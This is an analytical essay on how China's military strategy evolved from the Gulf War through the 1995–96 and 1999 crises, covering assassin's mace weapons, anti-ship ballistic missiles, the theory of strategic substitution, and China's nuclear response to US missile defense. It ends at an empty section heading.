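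The timing suggests that the Soviet collapse was not the main cause of the 1993 strategy. The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, nine months after the CMC had ordered its study and six months after Jiang had begun discussing a strategic guideline. China had also already stopped preparing mainly for a Soviet invasion. Deng decided in 1985 that the danger of total war had receded, and the 1988 guideline shifted the PLA toward local wars. That guideline did not explain how to fight them or with what forces, and the Gulf War filled that gap. The Soviet collapse may still have made Taiwan harder to manage, because Beijing could no longer play the two superpowers off against each other.

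Taiwan is a stronger rival explanation. Liu Huaqing began work on long-term military plans in March 1990, and he and his staff identified Taiwan as a prominent problem. By that autumn, before the bombing of Iraq began, he had concluded that the PLA urgently needed a program for the next decade. The American sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan in 1992 added to the pressure. China would probably have revised its strategy in these years even without the Gulf War. But the focus on Taiwan explains only where the PLA might fight. The new strategy's emphasis on high technology and joint operations came from the Gulf War, and that emphasis makes 1993 a major change in Fravel's sense.

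Lai's argument about Jiang's ambitions is harder to test. Jiang had never served in the military, and Deng had criticized leaders who were too cautious, apparently with Jiang in mind. A strategy of his own would have strengthened Jiang's control over the army. Lai also says that Jiang met Deng privately in September 1992 and showed him Yang Baibing's list of candidates for senior commands, and that Deng then removed Yang. That story comes from a book published in Hong Kong and may be unreliable. Even if it is accurate, it helps explain why Jiang wanted to announce a strategy soon after October 1992 more than it explains its content.

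Liu Huaqing's memoirs raise a more serious problem for Fravel's claim that the split held up the decision. Liu recalled that the General Staff proposed adjusting the guideline at the beginning of the 1990s, and that a CMC meeting under Yang Shangkun reached a kind of consensus on it. Yang thought the matter so secret that only the leaders of the military regions learned of it. If Liu remembered correctly, the generals could agree on strategy while the party was still divided, and the split mostly delayed a change that the whole army could act on. The delay was also short, since fewer than two years passed between the first study and Jiang's speech, and research would have taken up part of that time anyway. The eleven years China took to answer the Soviet threat after 1969 are much better evidence for the effect of disunity.

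Fravel's theory also rests on only three major changes since 1949, and it does not cover Mao's intervention in 1964. Another risk is circular reasoning, in which a shift in warfare is judged significant because China reacted to it. Fravel guards against this by relying on military historians, who single out the 1973 Arab-Israeli War and the Gulf War as the most influential recent conflicts. That makes the explanation credible for 1993, but it is less helpful for a technology that no one has yet used in a war.

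### How much China copied

China responded mostly by emulating the coalition. The joint operations, the larger role for air and naval forces, and the emphasis on striking key points all resembled what the coalition had done. Ding Henggao, who had helped plan the 863 program, was still running defense science in 1994, when his *Reforming Defense Science, Technology, and Industry* called for faster weapons research to reach the "advanced world level." The National Interest's *The 1 Picture (And War) That Haunts China's Military Like No Other* likewise describes how the PLA began to value air power above ground power and to build up its own long-range precision strike.

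Some of the copying had begun before the Gulf War. After the Tiananmen crackdown, Washington suspended a program to upgrade the electronics of China's best fighter, the J-8 II. Liu Huaqing then sent a delegation to Moscow, which was willing to sell the modern Su-27, and China bought it in 1992. The Gulf War strengthened Liu's case for better weapons, which China was already seeking.

Asymmetric counters were a smaller part of the response. This part included the assassin's maces, the symposium's insistence that the PLA must still be able to beat a better-equipped enemy, and a revised version of the training slogan "three attacks, three defenses." In the 1970s the slogan had meant fighting tanks, aircraft and paratroopers while protecting against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. By 2001 it meant shooting down stealth aircraft, cruise missiles and attack helicopters while protecting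 against precision strikes, jamming and surveillance. This approach was close to what the air defense specialists had recommended in 1991, and much cheaper than building an air force like the American one.

Conventional missiles are difficult to classify. China was copying the American ability to strike precisely at long range, since a missile that hits an airfield does the same job as a bomber with guided bombs. But it chose a weapon that needs neither a first-rate pilot nor control of the air, both of which the PLA lacked.

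Chinese officers did not all agree on this mixture. Liu Huaqing had wanted large surface ships since the 1970s, and in 1975 he proposed having an aircraft carrier in service by 1990, because he expected China to depend on overseas trade. He was away from Beijing during the December 1992 symposium and barely discusses the resulting strategy in his memoirs. Lai infers that Liu was uneasy with the strategy because missiles might deter Taiwan from declaring independence but could not bring about unification or protect shipping, and would antagonize the United States. Liu's near silence is weak evidence for this. In 2012 Wu Zhengyu, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, still argued that land-based anti-ship missiles did nothing for China's overseas interests and that a surface fleet of limited size would worry Washington less.

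## The crises of 1995–1999 and the "assassin's mace" weapons

The PLA's task under the 1993 strategic guideline would take decades, and China had little money for it. China's leaders decided they could not wait that long because of two confrontations with the United States, one over Taiwan in 1995 and 1996 and one after the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. They looked for a few weapons that might soon deter a much stronger enemy, beginning with conventional ballistic missiles. Officers often called such weapons *shashoujian*, or assassin's maces, the term Zhang Wannian had used when he proposed them in 1992.

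### An old word with many translations

The three characters of *shashoujian* mean "kill," "hand" and a kind of club or sword. Bruzdzinski's *Demystifying Shashoujian* describes the club as a rod 15 to 20 inches long that a fighter could hide in a wide sleeve. A forged one could break a sword or crush a skull through a helmet. In one folk tale, a general of the Tang dynasty (618–907) teaches his cousin to fight with the club but keeps his best move, the *shashoujian*, to himself so that the cousin cannot surpass him. The word can therefore mean a secret technique as well as a weapon.

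The closest thing to a military definition covers both senses. In 2002 Yang Zhibo, a senior colonel at the air force's command college, defined *shashoujian* as "whatever the PLA needs to win future local wars" under high-technology conditions. Yang included combat methods as well as weapons, and thought China would need a system spanning all the services, not one or two advanced arms. Yang also thought China could use foreign technology but should not buy a complete system abroad, because the enemy would already know how it worked, foreign governments might refuse to sell it, and a war could cut off supplies. This definition is much broader than Zhang's idea of a few carefully chosen weapons and includes almost anything an army would want.

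The U.S. government's Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which translated foreign media, had rendered the Chinese word for "assassin's mace" in at least 15 ways since 1996. Bruzdzinski's examples include "magic weapon," "silver bullets," "trump card weapons" and "vital acupuncture point weapons." A search for any one English phrase would have missed most of the uses. When Bruzdzinski put the Chinese word back everywhere, he noticed that PLA writers had begun using it as more than a figure of speech in 1995, and that this had become obvious by 1999.

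Michael Pillsbury, an American defense analyst who wrote studies of China for the Pentagon, drew attention to the term. He collected more than 20 Chinese articles that used it and noted that their authors were increasingly senior. When he asked one PLA strategist about it, the man said he could not discuss it. Pillsbury later wrote of a Chinese military program called "Assassin's Mace." *A Secret Plot by an Ancient Civilization to Take Over the World*, a review in China Focus, objected that many of his claims rest on private conversations with Chinese hawks, defectors and intelligence officials, which nobody else can check.

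The Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston thought American analysts were reading too much into a common idiom. According to *Shashoujian* (China-US Focus, 2013), he counted uses of the term and found it almost absent from Chinese political and military language before 1999, though economics writers used it widely and it was common in popular culture. Johnston commented on drafts of the article, so it probably represents his view fairly. PLA writers also apply the term to foreign weapons. In April 1998 the PLA's newspaper credited the United States with at least five assassin's maces, including the F-117 stealth aircraft, the B-2 bomber and the Tomahawk cruise missile.

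The Pentagon used the term "assassin's mace" in every annual report on Chinese military power from fiscal year 2003 to 2009 and dropped it in 2010. Johnston was right that one can infer little about Chinese strategy from the word alone, but an everyday word can also name a real priority, as "moonshot" has in English. The decisions China's leaders made after the two crises are better evidence of whether the country was developing such weapons.

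### Export missiles and the Taiwan Strait crisis

China had conventional ballistic missiles to fire near Taiwan in 1995 largely by accident. In the 1980s the government told the defense industry to earn money, so the industry developed short-range missiles with conventional warheads for customers in the Middle East. Washington then pressed Beijing not to export them.

The Second Artillery, the PLA's missile force, had operated only nuclear weapons, and China now expected local wars in which it would probably have no use for them. When the leadership asked what part the force would play in such a war, its officers proposed arming it with conventional missiles. Fiona Cunningham, in a 2025 talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, quoted a missile base commander who said it would be a deep humiliation if the force could do nothing to help. The conventional missile force began with an unsold export product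 and one military branch's effort to stay relevant, rather than as a response to an American leap.

The crisis began when the United States gave Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, a visa to visit Cornell University. Beijing believed that Lee wanted independence and that Washington was beginning to support him. It responded in mid-1995 with exercises and missile firings. In March 1996, as Taiwan's presidential election approached, China held more exercises and fired more missiles, and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups.

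Cunningham dates the decision to build a bigger conventional missile force to December 1995. The new missiles were to have longer range and better accuracy, and their targets would include American forces in the region as well as Taiwan. She told ChinaTalk that conventional missiles and assassin's mace weapons, which were mostly missiles too, featured prominently in the five-year defense plan that began between the two rounds of exercises.

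Beijing made the missile decision about three months before the carriers arrived, although accounts of the crisis often treat their arrival as the shock that set off China's buildup. At the time of the decision, Beijing already had reason to think that the United States would intervene in a war over Taiwan, which had been uncertain before the visa. Chinese military leaders had also concluded that the 1995 missile firings were a good way to discourage independence and keep the Americans out.

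The timing is weaker evidence for the effect of the crisis than it looks, because China would have settled its plan for 1996 to 2000 around the end of 1995 anyway, and the Second Artillery had been asking for a conventional role since the late 1980s. Cunningham infers the leaders' reasoning from a series of meetings, not from a document stating it. The crisis probably explains why the missiles got so much of a small budget, and why China began to consider using them against American forces.

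Bombers were an alternative, but in January 1996, soon after the plan was complete, Liu Huaqing acknowledged how backward China's were. Modernizing them would have taken a long time. In 2024 China was still developing its first bomber able to reach another continent.

### Belgrade and the lessons of Kosovo

On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia over Kosovo, an American B-2 dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The US government blamed an outdated map. China's leaders did not believe that a military so advanced could make such a mistake, and many still think the attack was deliberate.

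Cunningham recounts in *CLM Insights Interview with Fiona S. Cunningham* that Jiang Zemin then told the PLA to search urgently for more leverage over the United States. Zhang Wannian, by then a vice chairman of the CMC, passed on the order. Fu Quanyou, the chief of the general staff, warned officers that they had to work out how to "win from a position of inferiority." Small groups in the PLA then studied the Kosovo war, investigated the options and drew up recommendations, which eventually reached Jiang. He approved the result, but he had no strong views of his own on which weapons China should acquire and left the military to run the search.

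The PLA decided that the missile force it was already building would not be enough. It recommended adding cyberattacks, and Jiang later approved anti-satellite weapons as well.

Other Chinese observers drew more conventional lessons from the war. In the South China Morning Post's *How the 1999 Belgrade embassy bombing by US was a ‘wake-up’ call for China* (2024), the retired PLA colonel Yue Gang recalls how impressed the PLA was that the bombs had gone through several floors of the embassy, some reaching the basement, and says that China had to master such weapons. China also gave priority to better air defenses, including early warning satellites, radar that could detect stealth aircraft, and a way to intercept cruise missiles. Ni Lexiong, the Shanghai military expert, says that NATO had shown for the first time that air strikes alone could subdue a country. Acting on these lessons meant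 doing more of the copying and defensive work that the PLA had begun after the Gulf War.

Yugoslavia's defeat encouraged some officers. One Chinese assessment praised the "outstanding performance" of the Yugoslav army under bombing and described "great prospects" for a weaker force in a high-technology war. Bruzdzinski calls this conclusion a leap, because the Yugoslav army hid equipment from NATO's aircraft but did not overcome NATO. Yu Guohua, a lecturer at the PLA's National Defense University, admitted that no weaker side had yet won a high-technology local war, but explained that such wars had a short history and that those fought so far had been unusual.

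In 1999, the PLA's Lanzhou command studied the decade's wars and called for a few world-class assassin's maces to deter a strong enemy, and for tactics in which a small blow to a weak point would disrupt the enemy's whole operation. The National Defense University also set up a center that year to study a war against Taiwan. According to a press report from 2000, the center's findings on Kosovo and Chechnya went to the Central Military Commission.

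China was already seeking such weapons before the Belgrade bombing in May 1999. In August 1998 the defense minister, Chi Haotian, reportedly named assassin's maces among the tasks Jiang had set for the military. In February 1999 Fu Quanyou wrote that a poorly equipped army needed them to defeat a better-equipped one. The search became more urgent after the bombing. In August 1999 Jiang called on the PLA to master several new ones "as quickly as possible." This gives some support to Horowitz's doubts about how much the particular crises mattered. China would probably have built assassin's maces without the bombing, but perhaps more slowly.

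It is harder to tell how much the crisis increased military spending. The defense budget fell to a record low of 1.03 percent of GDP in 1997, according to Yue. From 1999 the budget grew by more than 10 percent a year for over a decade. Yet a Hong Kong newspaper reported in August 2000 that Jiang had rejected the PLA's requests for large increases and ordered it to develop assassin's mace weapons instead. These accounts may both be true, since the PLA could have asked for much more than it got.

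The Australian defense magazine ADBR writes that the bombing convinced influential party members that war between China and the United States was inevitable. If so, they held a belief that can lead to a preventive attack. Jiang ordered research and weapons, however, and no known source shows that anyone proposed such an attack. PLA writers did want assassin's maces that could strike first as well as survive an attack and retaliate. They were discussing how to fight a war with a superior enemy, so this is evidence of interest in operational preemption.

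### The code-named programs

ADBR uses the name 995 Project for the crash effort that followed the bombing. The number apparently stands for May 1999, on the same pattern as 863. The project was meant to explore a new generation of weapons so that China could skip stages in building a high-technology arms industry.

Tai Ming Cheung, a specialist on China's defense industry, describes a similar push in *How China's Defense Innovation System Is Advancing the Country's Military Technological Rise* (2018), though he doesn't mention 995. He lists the Gulf War, the tension over Taiwan and the Belgrade bombing as shocks that put growing pressure on the industry. He argues that the large state arms companies would very likely have kept to their old ways without outside threats and the personal support of top leaders. China then concentrated people and money on selected projects and used foreign technology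 heavily. He sees absorbing other countries' technology as a low-risk way to catch up, because others have already worked out the path.

Hong Kong newspapers reported three more programs, which Bruzdzinski describes:

| Program | Reported decision | Reported content |
|---|---|---|
| 998 | August 1999 | New weapons to resist American "hegemonism," and changes in foreign and nuclear policy |
| 126 | January 2000 | Six technology projects over 12 to 15 years, including aerospace, electronics and lasers |
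| 122 | December 2000 | New strategic weapons, both nuclear and high-technology |

Only the reports on 998 connect it to assassin's maces. They describe a strategic resolution that party leaders adopted at Beidaihe, the seaside resort where the leaders meet in summer. Pillsbury regarded an article by a party official, published in the PLA's newspaper in February 2001, as confirmation. But the passage Bruzdzinski quotes from it shows only that Jiang wanted new assassin's maces soon.

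Some of the leaked details also fit poorly with what China did later. The 998 decision supposedly included revising parts of the no-first-use policy and ending the policy of not forming alliances. China kept its nuclear pledge and has not built an alliance system like the American one. The leaders may have discussed such changes and dropped them, or the leak may have been partly invented. Bruzdzinski thinks China probably did establish the 998 Project, but says the available writings neither prove nor disprove a secret program.

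A single master program remains unproven, but there is better evidence for separate weapons projects under the assassin's mace label. In July 2002 the missile force's newspaper reported that the CMC and the PLA's four general departments had approved "several projects for *shashoujian* weapons." Some were already in service, and others had final designs and would soon go to missile units. So Pillsbury was right that the term could refer to actual weapons under development, even if Johnston was right that it was an ordinary word.

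### Hitting a ship at sea

A missile that can hit an airfield cannot necessarily hit a ship, because the ship moves. In the late 1990s General Liu Jingsong, the head of the PLA's Academy of Military Science, was already discussing how to attack an American aircraft carrier with assassin's mace weapons. Others looked for moments when a carrier was especially vulnerable. In October 2000 Russian fighters flew low over the USS Kitty Hawk while it was taking on supplies, and a PLA researcher cited this as proof that even advanced forces go through dangerous phases. In 2002 another writer compared a carrier to an island with nowhere to hide and listed its five main threats as aircraft, submarines, anti-ship missiles, torpedoes and mines, without singling out ballistic missiles.

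China's most striking response was the DF-21D, a truck-mounted ballistic missile with a range of about 1,500 kilometers and a warhead that can steer toward a ship. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2012) studied it as one of four Chinese weapons that analysts had called surprises.

Before it can fire the missile, China must find the carrier with satellites, long-range radar, aircraft or ships, and distinguish it from tankers and other large vessels. It must also keep track of the carrier, report its position to a command post, get permission to fire and send the coordinates to a launcher. Once the warhead reenters the atmosphere, its own sensor must find the carrier and guide the warhead to it.

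Delay quickly makes this harder. The missile needs roughly ten minutes to fly 1,500 kilometers. In that time a carrier moving at 30 knots can travel about 9 kilometers in any direction, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 270 square kilometers. If the last sighting was half an hour old at launch, the circle grows to about 4,300 square kilometers, a large area for a sensor to search in the last moments of flight.

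An opponent can break the chain in several places, for example by jamming the radar, using decoys or attacking the satellites. Chinese officers understood this well, because they planned to do the same to the Americans. A text from the National Defense University recommended attacking the places where an enemy gathers information, the channels that carry it and the centers that process it. In April 1999 the PLA scholar An Weiping said China's main military shortages included reconnaissance, command and control, and precision-guided munitions, all of which the anti-ship missile requires.

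*Chinese ASBM Development* (Erickson, 2009) still divided China's anti-ship ballistic missile program into "knowns and unknowns." In December 2010 Admiral Robert Willard, then the U.S. commander in the Pacific, said the missile had reached an early operational stage. China fired anti-ship ballistic missiles into the South China Sea in August 2020, and a retired Chinese officer later said they had hit a moving ship. China has not released evidence that would let outsiders check this claim. Even a confirmed hit on a test ship would reveal little about whether the missile could hit a carrier whose group was jamming, changing course and shooting at the incoming warhead. The missile may still deter American commanders, because they cannot be sure it would fail.

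Assassin's maces were not always quick to develop. China could expand its force of ordinary conventional missiles early because it already had a design. But it took about 14 years to get the DF-21D, a missile that could threaten carriers like those the United States deployed in March 1996. The DF-21D was also a clearer asymmetric counter than the earlier missiles, since it let China target carriers without building a comparable fleet.

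The United States has since adapted. It is spreading its forces over more bases in Asia so that China cannot destroy them all in a few strikes. It has also emulated China by deploying similar missiles on land, which the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with Moscow had prevented until Washington withdrew in 2019. It has since placed Typhon missile launchers in the Philippines. Cunningham said at the UCLA Burkle Center that Chinese strategists had at first doubted that American allies would accept such weapons.

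### The theory of strategic substitution

Cunningham's theory of strategic substitution explains why China turned to missiles, cyberattacks and anti-satellite weapons after these crises. It starts from a dilemma. A state with nuclear weapons may want to use military pressure on another one, but it doesn't want to cause a nuclear war. The argument then goes as follows:

1. A crisis exposes a leverage deficit. Leaders realize that in the next dispute they would have to make humiliating concessions or fight a war they would probably lose. Without such a crisis, they simply carry on with their existing plans for the military.
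2. The leaders want new leverage quickly, and they want threats that the enemy will believe.
3. Building forces that can win a conventional war takes too long. Zhang Wannian warned the PLA about its conventional weakness and its limited budget.
4. Threatening to use nuclear weapons first is not believable against an enemy that can retaliate in kind. Zhu Guangya, a nuclear scientist who advised the PLA on weapons, doubted that it would work.
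5. Certain non-nuclear weapons are faster to acquire than a superior conventional force and less destructive than nuclear weapons. Threats to use them are therefore easier to believe.

Pakistan and Russia have relied on nuclear threats, and since the Cold War the United States has relied on its ability to win conventionally. China combined its new weapons with a policy of not using nuclear weapons first. If China attacked with conventional missiles, the United States would have to accept the damage, fight on without nuclear weapons, or take responsibility for using them first. *Strategic Substitution* (Cunningham 2022) describes this as deliberately creating a risk of nuclear war to make up for conventional weakness.

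Cunningham looks for advanced weapons that can do large-scale damage and are hard to defend against. Their use must also cross an important line in a limited war, as a missile attack on an American base in Japan would, and they must have some technical connection to nuclear forces that could escalate a war by accident. Conventional missiles meet this last condition because some can also carry nuclear warheads, and an enemy may not know which kind of warhead is coming. Armed drones have only recently become plausible substitutes. AI does not qualify because it is a general-purpose technology, although it could improve all of these weapons.

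The best evidence for the theory is that China had the basic technology for some time before it invested heavily. It could have expanded its conventional missile force before 1995, and PLA researchers had been studying computer viruses as weapons since the Gulf War. Cunningham also compares each weapon with a similar one that China did not develop for the same purpose, such as the bomber. These comparisons led her to add two influences that the decision-makers did not discuss openly: whether China's industry could supply a weapon and whether the party could keep control over it.

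This makes the theory more convincing about what China wanted than about which weapon it would choose. If the United States had allowed the missile exports, or if China had owned good bombers, its leaders might have solved the same problem differently. The theory also rests on one country. Cunningham considered other states at length and concluded that only China has adopted the whole combination, though Iran, Japan and others share some of its concerns.

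Cunningham acknowledges weaknesses in the strategy. It is untested in a serious crisis, and it leaves the United States free to keep fighting a conventional war or to make nuclear threats. China's leaders later became more worried about retaliation in kind, and American countermeasures have reduced the value of some of the weapons. Still, she thinks that until recently the strategy was a successful stopgap while China modernized its conventional forces.

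Reviewing Cunningham's *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, Kania (2025) accepts much of the book's theory but questions how sharply it separates political crises from displays of military power. The two overlapped in 1996, when American carriers came near Taiwan, and in 1999, when American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade. Kania also gives more weight to the idea of a revolution in military affairs, which was spreading through the PLA before the Belgrade bombing and led Chinese strategists to expect that information would decide future wars. Chinese leaders may therefore have chosen these weapons partly because they believed in a new kind of warfare, and not only because they needed leverage soon.

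Kania also doubts that China can control escalation as carefully as its strategists expect. An enemy might mistake a warning for the start of a larger attack, especially where nuclear and conventional forces use the same command systems. Two decades earlier, Bruzdzinski had a related worry, that leaders who believed assurances about the assassin's mace might start a war they would lose. According to one participant in a PLA conference in April 2002, officers there heard that China could win a war over Taiwan "without any doubt," even with some American involvement, and that it had an assassin's mace unknown to outsiders.

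Kania's most important objection is that nuclear first use, conventional victory and strategic substitution are not mutually exclusive. China is now expanding its nuclear, conventional and information-age forces at the same time, although it has not clearly changed its position on nuclear first use. Cunningham agrees that a state can build up other forces in the background while it relies on substitutes. In the late 1990s, when its budget was very small, China had to choose. It has much less need to choose today, so its choices then are a weaker guide to how it would respond to another shock. Kania suggests watching which forces Beijing protects if a slower economy forces it to choose again.

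## American missile defense and China's nuclear forces, 1999–2026

China's conventional missiles could deter the United States only if Washington also feared China's nuclear weapons. Otherwise an American president could answer an attack on a base in Japan with a nuclear threat, at little risk to American cities. China had very few nuclear missiles, and in January 1999 the Clinton administration said it would pursue a national missile defense. Reagan's missile shield was never deployed, but this time the United States deployed interceptors. Beijing tried diplomacy first and then improved its missiles slowly. Around 2020 it began the largest nuclear expansion in its history.

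### Why a thin shield worried China

In the mid-1990s, China had about 20 missiles that could reach the continental United States. All were liquid-fueled DF-5s. Crews had to fuel them before launch, and an enemy could destroy the missiles or the fuel stores while they did so. If an American first strike had destroyed nine out of ten missiles, China would have had about two left.

Clinton planned to put 100 interceptors in Alaska, according to IEER's *A Chinese Perspective on National Missile Defense*. The Pentagon's missile defense office intended to fire four at each target (Cole 2000), so 100 would be enough for 25 targets. Even if each interceptor missed half the time, all four would miss only one time in 16, as long as they didn't share a flaw that made them fail together. The first stage of the plan was much weaker, and the Nautilus Institute thought it might stop about five warheads.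 Washington said it was building the shield against countries like North Korea, but the same shield could also stop a handful of Chinese missiles.

The table shows how different counters change the result. It assumes a shield that can fire at 25 objects and never misses. The survival rates are only illustrative.

| China's force | Missiles left after a first strike | Objects the shield can fire at | Warheads that get through |
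|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in silos, 10 percent survive | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 200 in silos, 10 percent survive | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 20 on trucks, half survive | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 200 on trucks, half survive | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| 20 on trucks, half survive, three warheads each | 10 | 30 | 5 |
| 20 on trucks, half survive, one warhead and nine decoys each | 10 | 100 | 7 or 8 |
| 20 on trucks, half survive, gliding warheads out of the shield's reach | 10 | 0 | 10 |

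In this example, a tenfold increase and mobility together overwhelm the defense, though neither is enough alone. Putting several warheads on one missile costs less than building more missiles, but it means losing several warheads with each missile destroyed in a first strike. Decoys work because space has no air to slow a light balloon, so it flies alongside the heavy warhead and the defender has to shoot at both or tell them apart.

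A gliding warhead separates from its rocket and steers through the upper atmosphere, below the altitude where the American interceptors work. Fractional orbital bombardment puts a weapon briefly into orbit, then brings it down on its target, possibly from a direction the defender's radars don't cover. If this method worked, it would have the same effect as the entry in the last row of the table.

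*Ballistic Missile Threat Evolves* (Cirincione, 1999) reports that American intelligence agencies thought even North Korea could have cheaper countermeasures, such as balloons, chaff and low-power jammers, ready by the time it flight-tested a long-range missile. Russia and China had already developed many countermeasures.

### The campaign for the ABM Treaty

Clinton's plan conflicted with the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory. China had not signed the treaty but benefited from it. McDevitt (2000) writes in *Beijing's Bind* that preserving the treaty was the centerpiece of China's diplomatic effort to prevent the missile defense.

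Sha Zukang, who ran the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, led China's campaign against the American missile shield. He argued that it would undermine China's deterrent, wreck arms control, start an arms race in space and strengthen American dominance. He also warned that it could lead to a nuclear arms race (Pomfret, 1999, *China Warns Of New Arms Race*). In July 2000 Jiang Zemin and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint statement defending the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

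*China and Ballistic Missile Defense* (Roberts 2003) records no Chinese threat from these years to attack American missile defenses. Sha said China would reexamine its arms control policies, and hinted that it would not let anyone weaken its means of self-defense. By March 2001 he had softened his tone, and declined to tie China's position on the nuclear test ban to the fate of the ABM Treaty.

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002. A Chinese spokesman expressed regret and hoped that Washington would act "prudently," but China said little else. Roberts, who wrote his study for the Defense Intelligence Agency, gives several reasons for this muted response. The collision of an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter in April 2001 had shown how quickly the two countries could slide into confrontation. After the attacks of September 11, Jiang saw a chance to improve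 relations. Russia had also begun to accommodate Washington, and China could not stop American missile defense alone. Some Chinese experts even suspected a trick to make China spend itself into collapse, as they believed the Strategic Defense Initiative had done to the Soviet Union.

Many Americans concluded that Beijing had been bluffing. Roberts disagreed because China's leaders had wanted the ability to retaliate since they began developing nuclear weapons in the 1950s. He predicted that they would adapt their forces to American missile defenses, but that fear of an arms race would limit the buildup. He also wondered whether a China that saw itself replacing Russia as the second major power might one day want an arsenal to match that status.

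### The forecast of 200 missiles

In August 2000 American intelligence agencies gave Clinton a secret estimate of how other countries would respond to an American missile shield. Officials told the Washington Post and the New York Times that China was already modestly enlarging its force of about 20 intercontinental missiles, according to AFP's *Secret Report Says Missile Shield Could Spur China, Russia Nuke Buildup* (2000). They said that if the United States built the shield, China would probably expand to as many as 200 missiles to overwhelm it.

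The figure may have referred to warheads rather than missiles. AFP wrote of missiles in one place and of a tenfold increase in China's "nuclear arsenal" in another, and Salon's *Mutually assured dysfunction* (2000) mentions missiles and warheads together. Press accounts of a classified document are weak evidence of which was meant, so it is best to test the forecast against both missile and warhead counts.

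*Assuring Assured Retaliation* (Cunningham and Fravel, 2015) reports that by then about 40 Chinese missiles could reach the continental United States and another 20 could reach Alaska or Hawaii. Together they could deliver about 83 warheads. If the earlier estimate looked ahead to 2015, as its forecasts for North Korea and Iran did, it was more than three times too high for missiles and more than twice too high for warheads. The estimate was also conditional, and Washington only partly met the condition. At the end of 2017, the United States had 44 interceptors in place, fewer than half of Clinton's 100.

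Other American forecasts had a mixed record. Most of those in the next table come from *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), the latest edition of a long-running count. The congressional Cox Committee's forecast appears in the Heritage Foundation's *Theater Missile Defense*, and the estimate of about 2001 appears in an Arms Control Association report.

| Date of forecast | What the forecasters expected | What happened |
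|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Possibly more than 800 warheads by 1994 | Low 200s as late as 2020 |
| 1999, Defense Intelligence Agency | Possibly over 460 warheads by 2020 | Low 200s |
| 1999, Cox Committee | Over 100 long-range missiles with over 1,000 warheads by 2015 | About 60 missiles with 83 warheads |
| 2000 | As many as 200 missiles, if the United States built a shield | About 60 missiles in 2015 |
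| About 2001 | 75 to 100 warheads mainly for use against the United States by 2015 | About 83 |
| 2020, Pentagon | A doubling from the low 200s by 2030 | Over 600 by 2024 |

Forecasters mostly overestimated the growth of China's nuclear forces for about 35 years, then greatly underestimated it. A lack of money doesn't explain the long restraint. An analyst quoted in the Christian Science Monitor's *China threatens to boost nukes* put the cost of 200 intercontinental missiles at about $2 billion, less than 2 percent of China's foreign currency reserves at the time. American agencies seem to have based their forecasts on what a worried state with enough money would logically do, but China's leaders had a different idea of how large a nuclear force they needed.

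Kristensen and colleagues report that China now has 475 launchers for missiles that can reach the continental United States, and estimate that over 300 of these launchers may have missiles assigned. The forecast of 200 came true, but too late to count as a success. So much had changed by then that the growth can't simply be a response to the American missile defense of 2000.

### Assured retaliation

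Cunningham and Fravel call China's nuclear strategy assured retaliation. China tries to keep enough weapons that some would survive a first strike and could do damage the attacker would find unacceptable. It doesn't need to match the attacker's numbers to do this. Chinese leaders from Mao to Xi wanted nuclear weapons to deter nuclear attack and resist nuclear blackmail, not to win wars.

The Chinese experts whom Cunningham and Fravel interviewed in 2014 disagreed about how many weapons this requires. Some scholars thought it was enough if an American president could not rule out a single missile getting through. One expert wanted at least ten to get through. A Chinese participant in an unofficial dialogue thought that China needed 100 more missiles than the United States had interceptors.

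China began by making its missiles harder to find. In 1999 it tested the DF-31, a solid-fuel missile that travels on a truck and needs no fueling before launch. The DF-31 became available in 2006, but its range of about 7,200 kilometers was too short to reach the continental United States from its bases. An improved version, the DF-31A, could reach most of it. By 2015 analysts also believed that China had put three warheads on each of ten DF-5s. Work on these missiles had started well before 1999, so American missile defense can't have been the original reason for them, but it gave China another reason to continue.

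The experts regarded missile defense as the most serious threat to China's deterrent. They were less worried about Conventional Prompt Global Strike, an American program for hitting distant targets quickly with non-nuclear weapons, because they doubted that the United States could find enough of China's hidden missiles. Some worried about smaller attacks, and one imagined that American forces might destroy a nuclear missile, say they had mistaken it for a conventional one, and then destroy more and give the same explanation.

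If China responded to a conventional attack on its nuclear missiles by using nuclear weapons, it would violate its no-first-use pledge. The experts said that the government had decided how it would respond to such an attack but would not announce its decision. Cunningham and Fravel see this limited ambiguity as a way to deter an attack without the expense of building more missiles. They also warn that Washington may take it as a sign that the pledge is worthless.

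They predicted that China would keep its strategy and its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, and would expand its forces only modestly. The larger figures they heard were 100 or 200 missiles able to strike the United States. They based their predictions on PLA textbooks, more than 60 articles in a PLA journal, and interviews, but could not interview planners or operators in the missile force. The forecast of modest growth proved wrong within six years. The forecast about strategy has held up better so far; Kristensen and colleagues find little evidence that China has abandoned no first use.

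### Pressure on South Korea

In July 2016 the United States and South Korea announced that they would deploy an American missile defense battery called THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense) against North Korea. Its interceptors are designed to hit missiles falling toward targets in the region and could not stop one on its way to America. China worried more about the radar. American radars of this type help the defense tell decoys from warheads. Chinese experts had told Cunningham and Fravel two years before the announcement that the missile defenses in East Asia were far more capable than North Korea's missiles required.

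Van Oudenaren (2025), in *China's Responses to the U.S. "Golden Dome" Missile Defense Initiative*, describes the response as an extended campaign of economic coercion against South Korea. Beijing curbed group tours there and put pressure on Lotte, the Korean company that had provided the site. The battery stayed in place. China had responded to the end of the ABM Treaty in 2002 with only a statement of regret, so it was evidently more willing to punish a weaker ally that depended on the Chinese market than to confront the United States.

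### The silo fields and the orbital test

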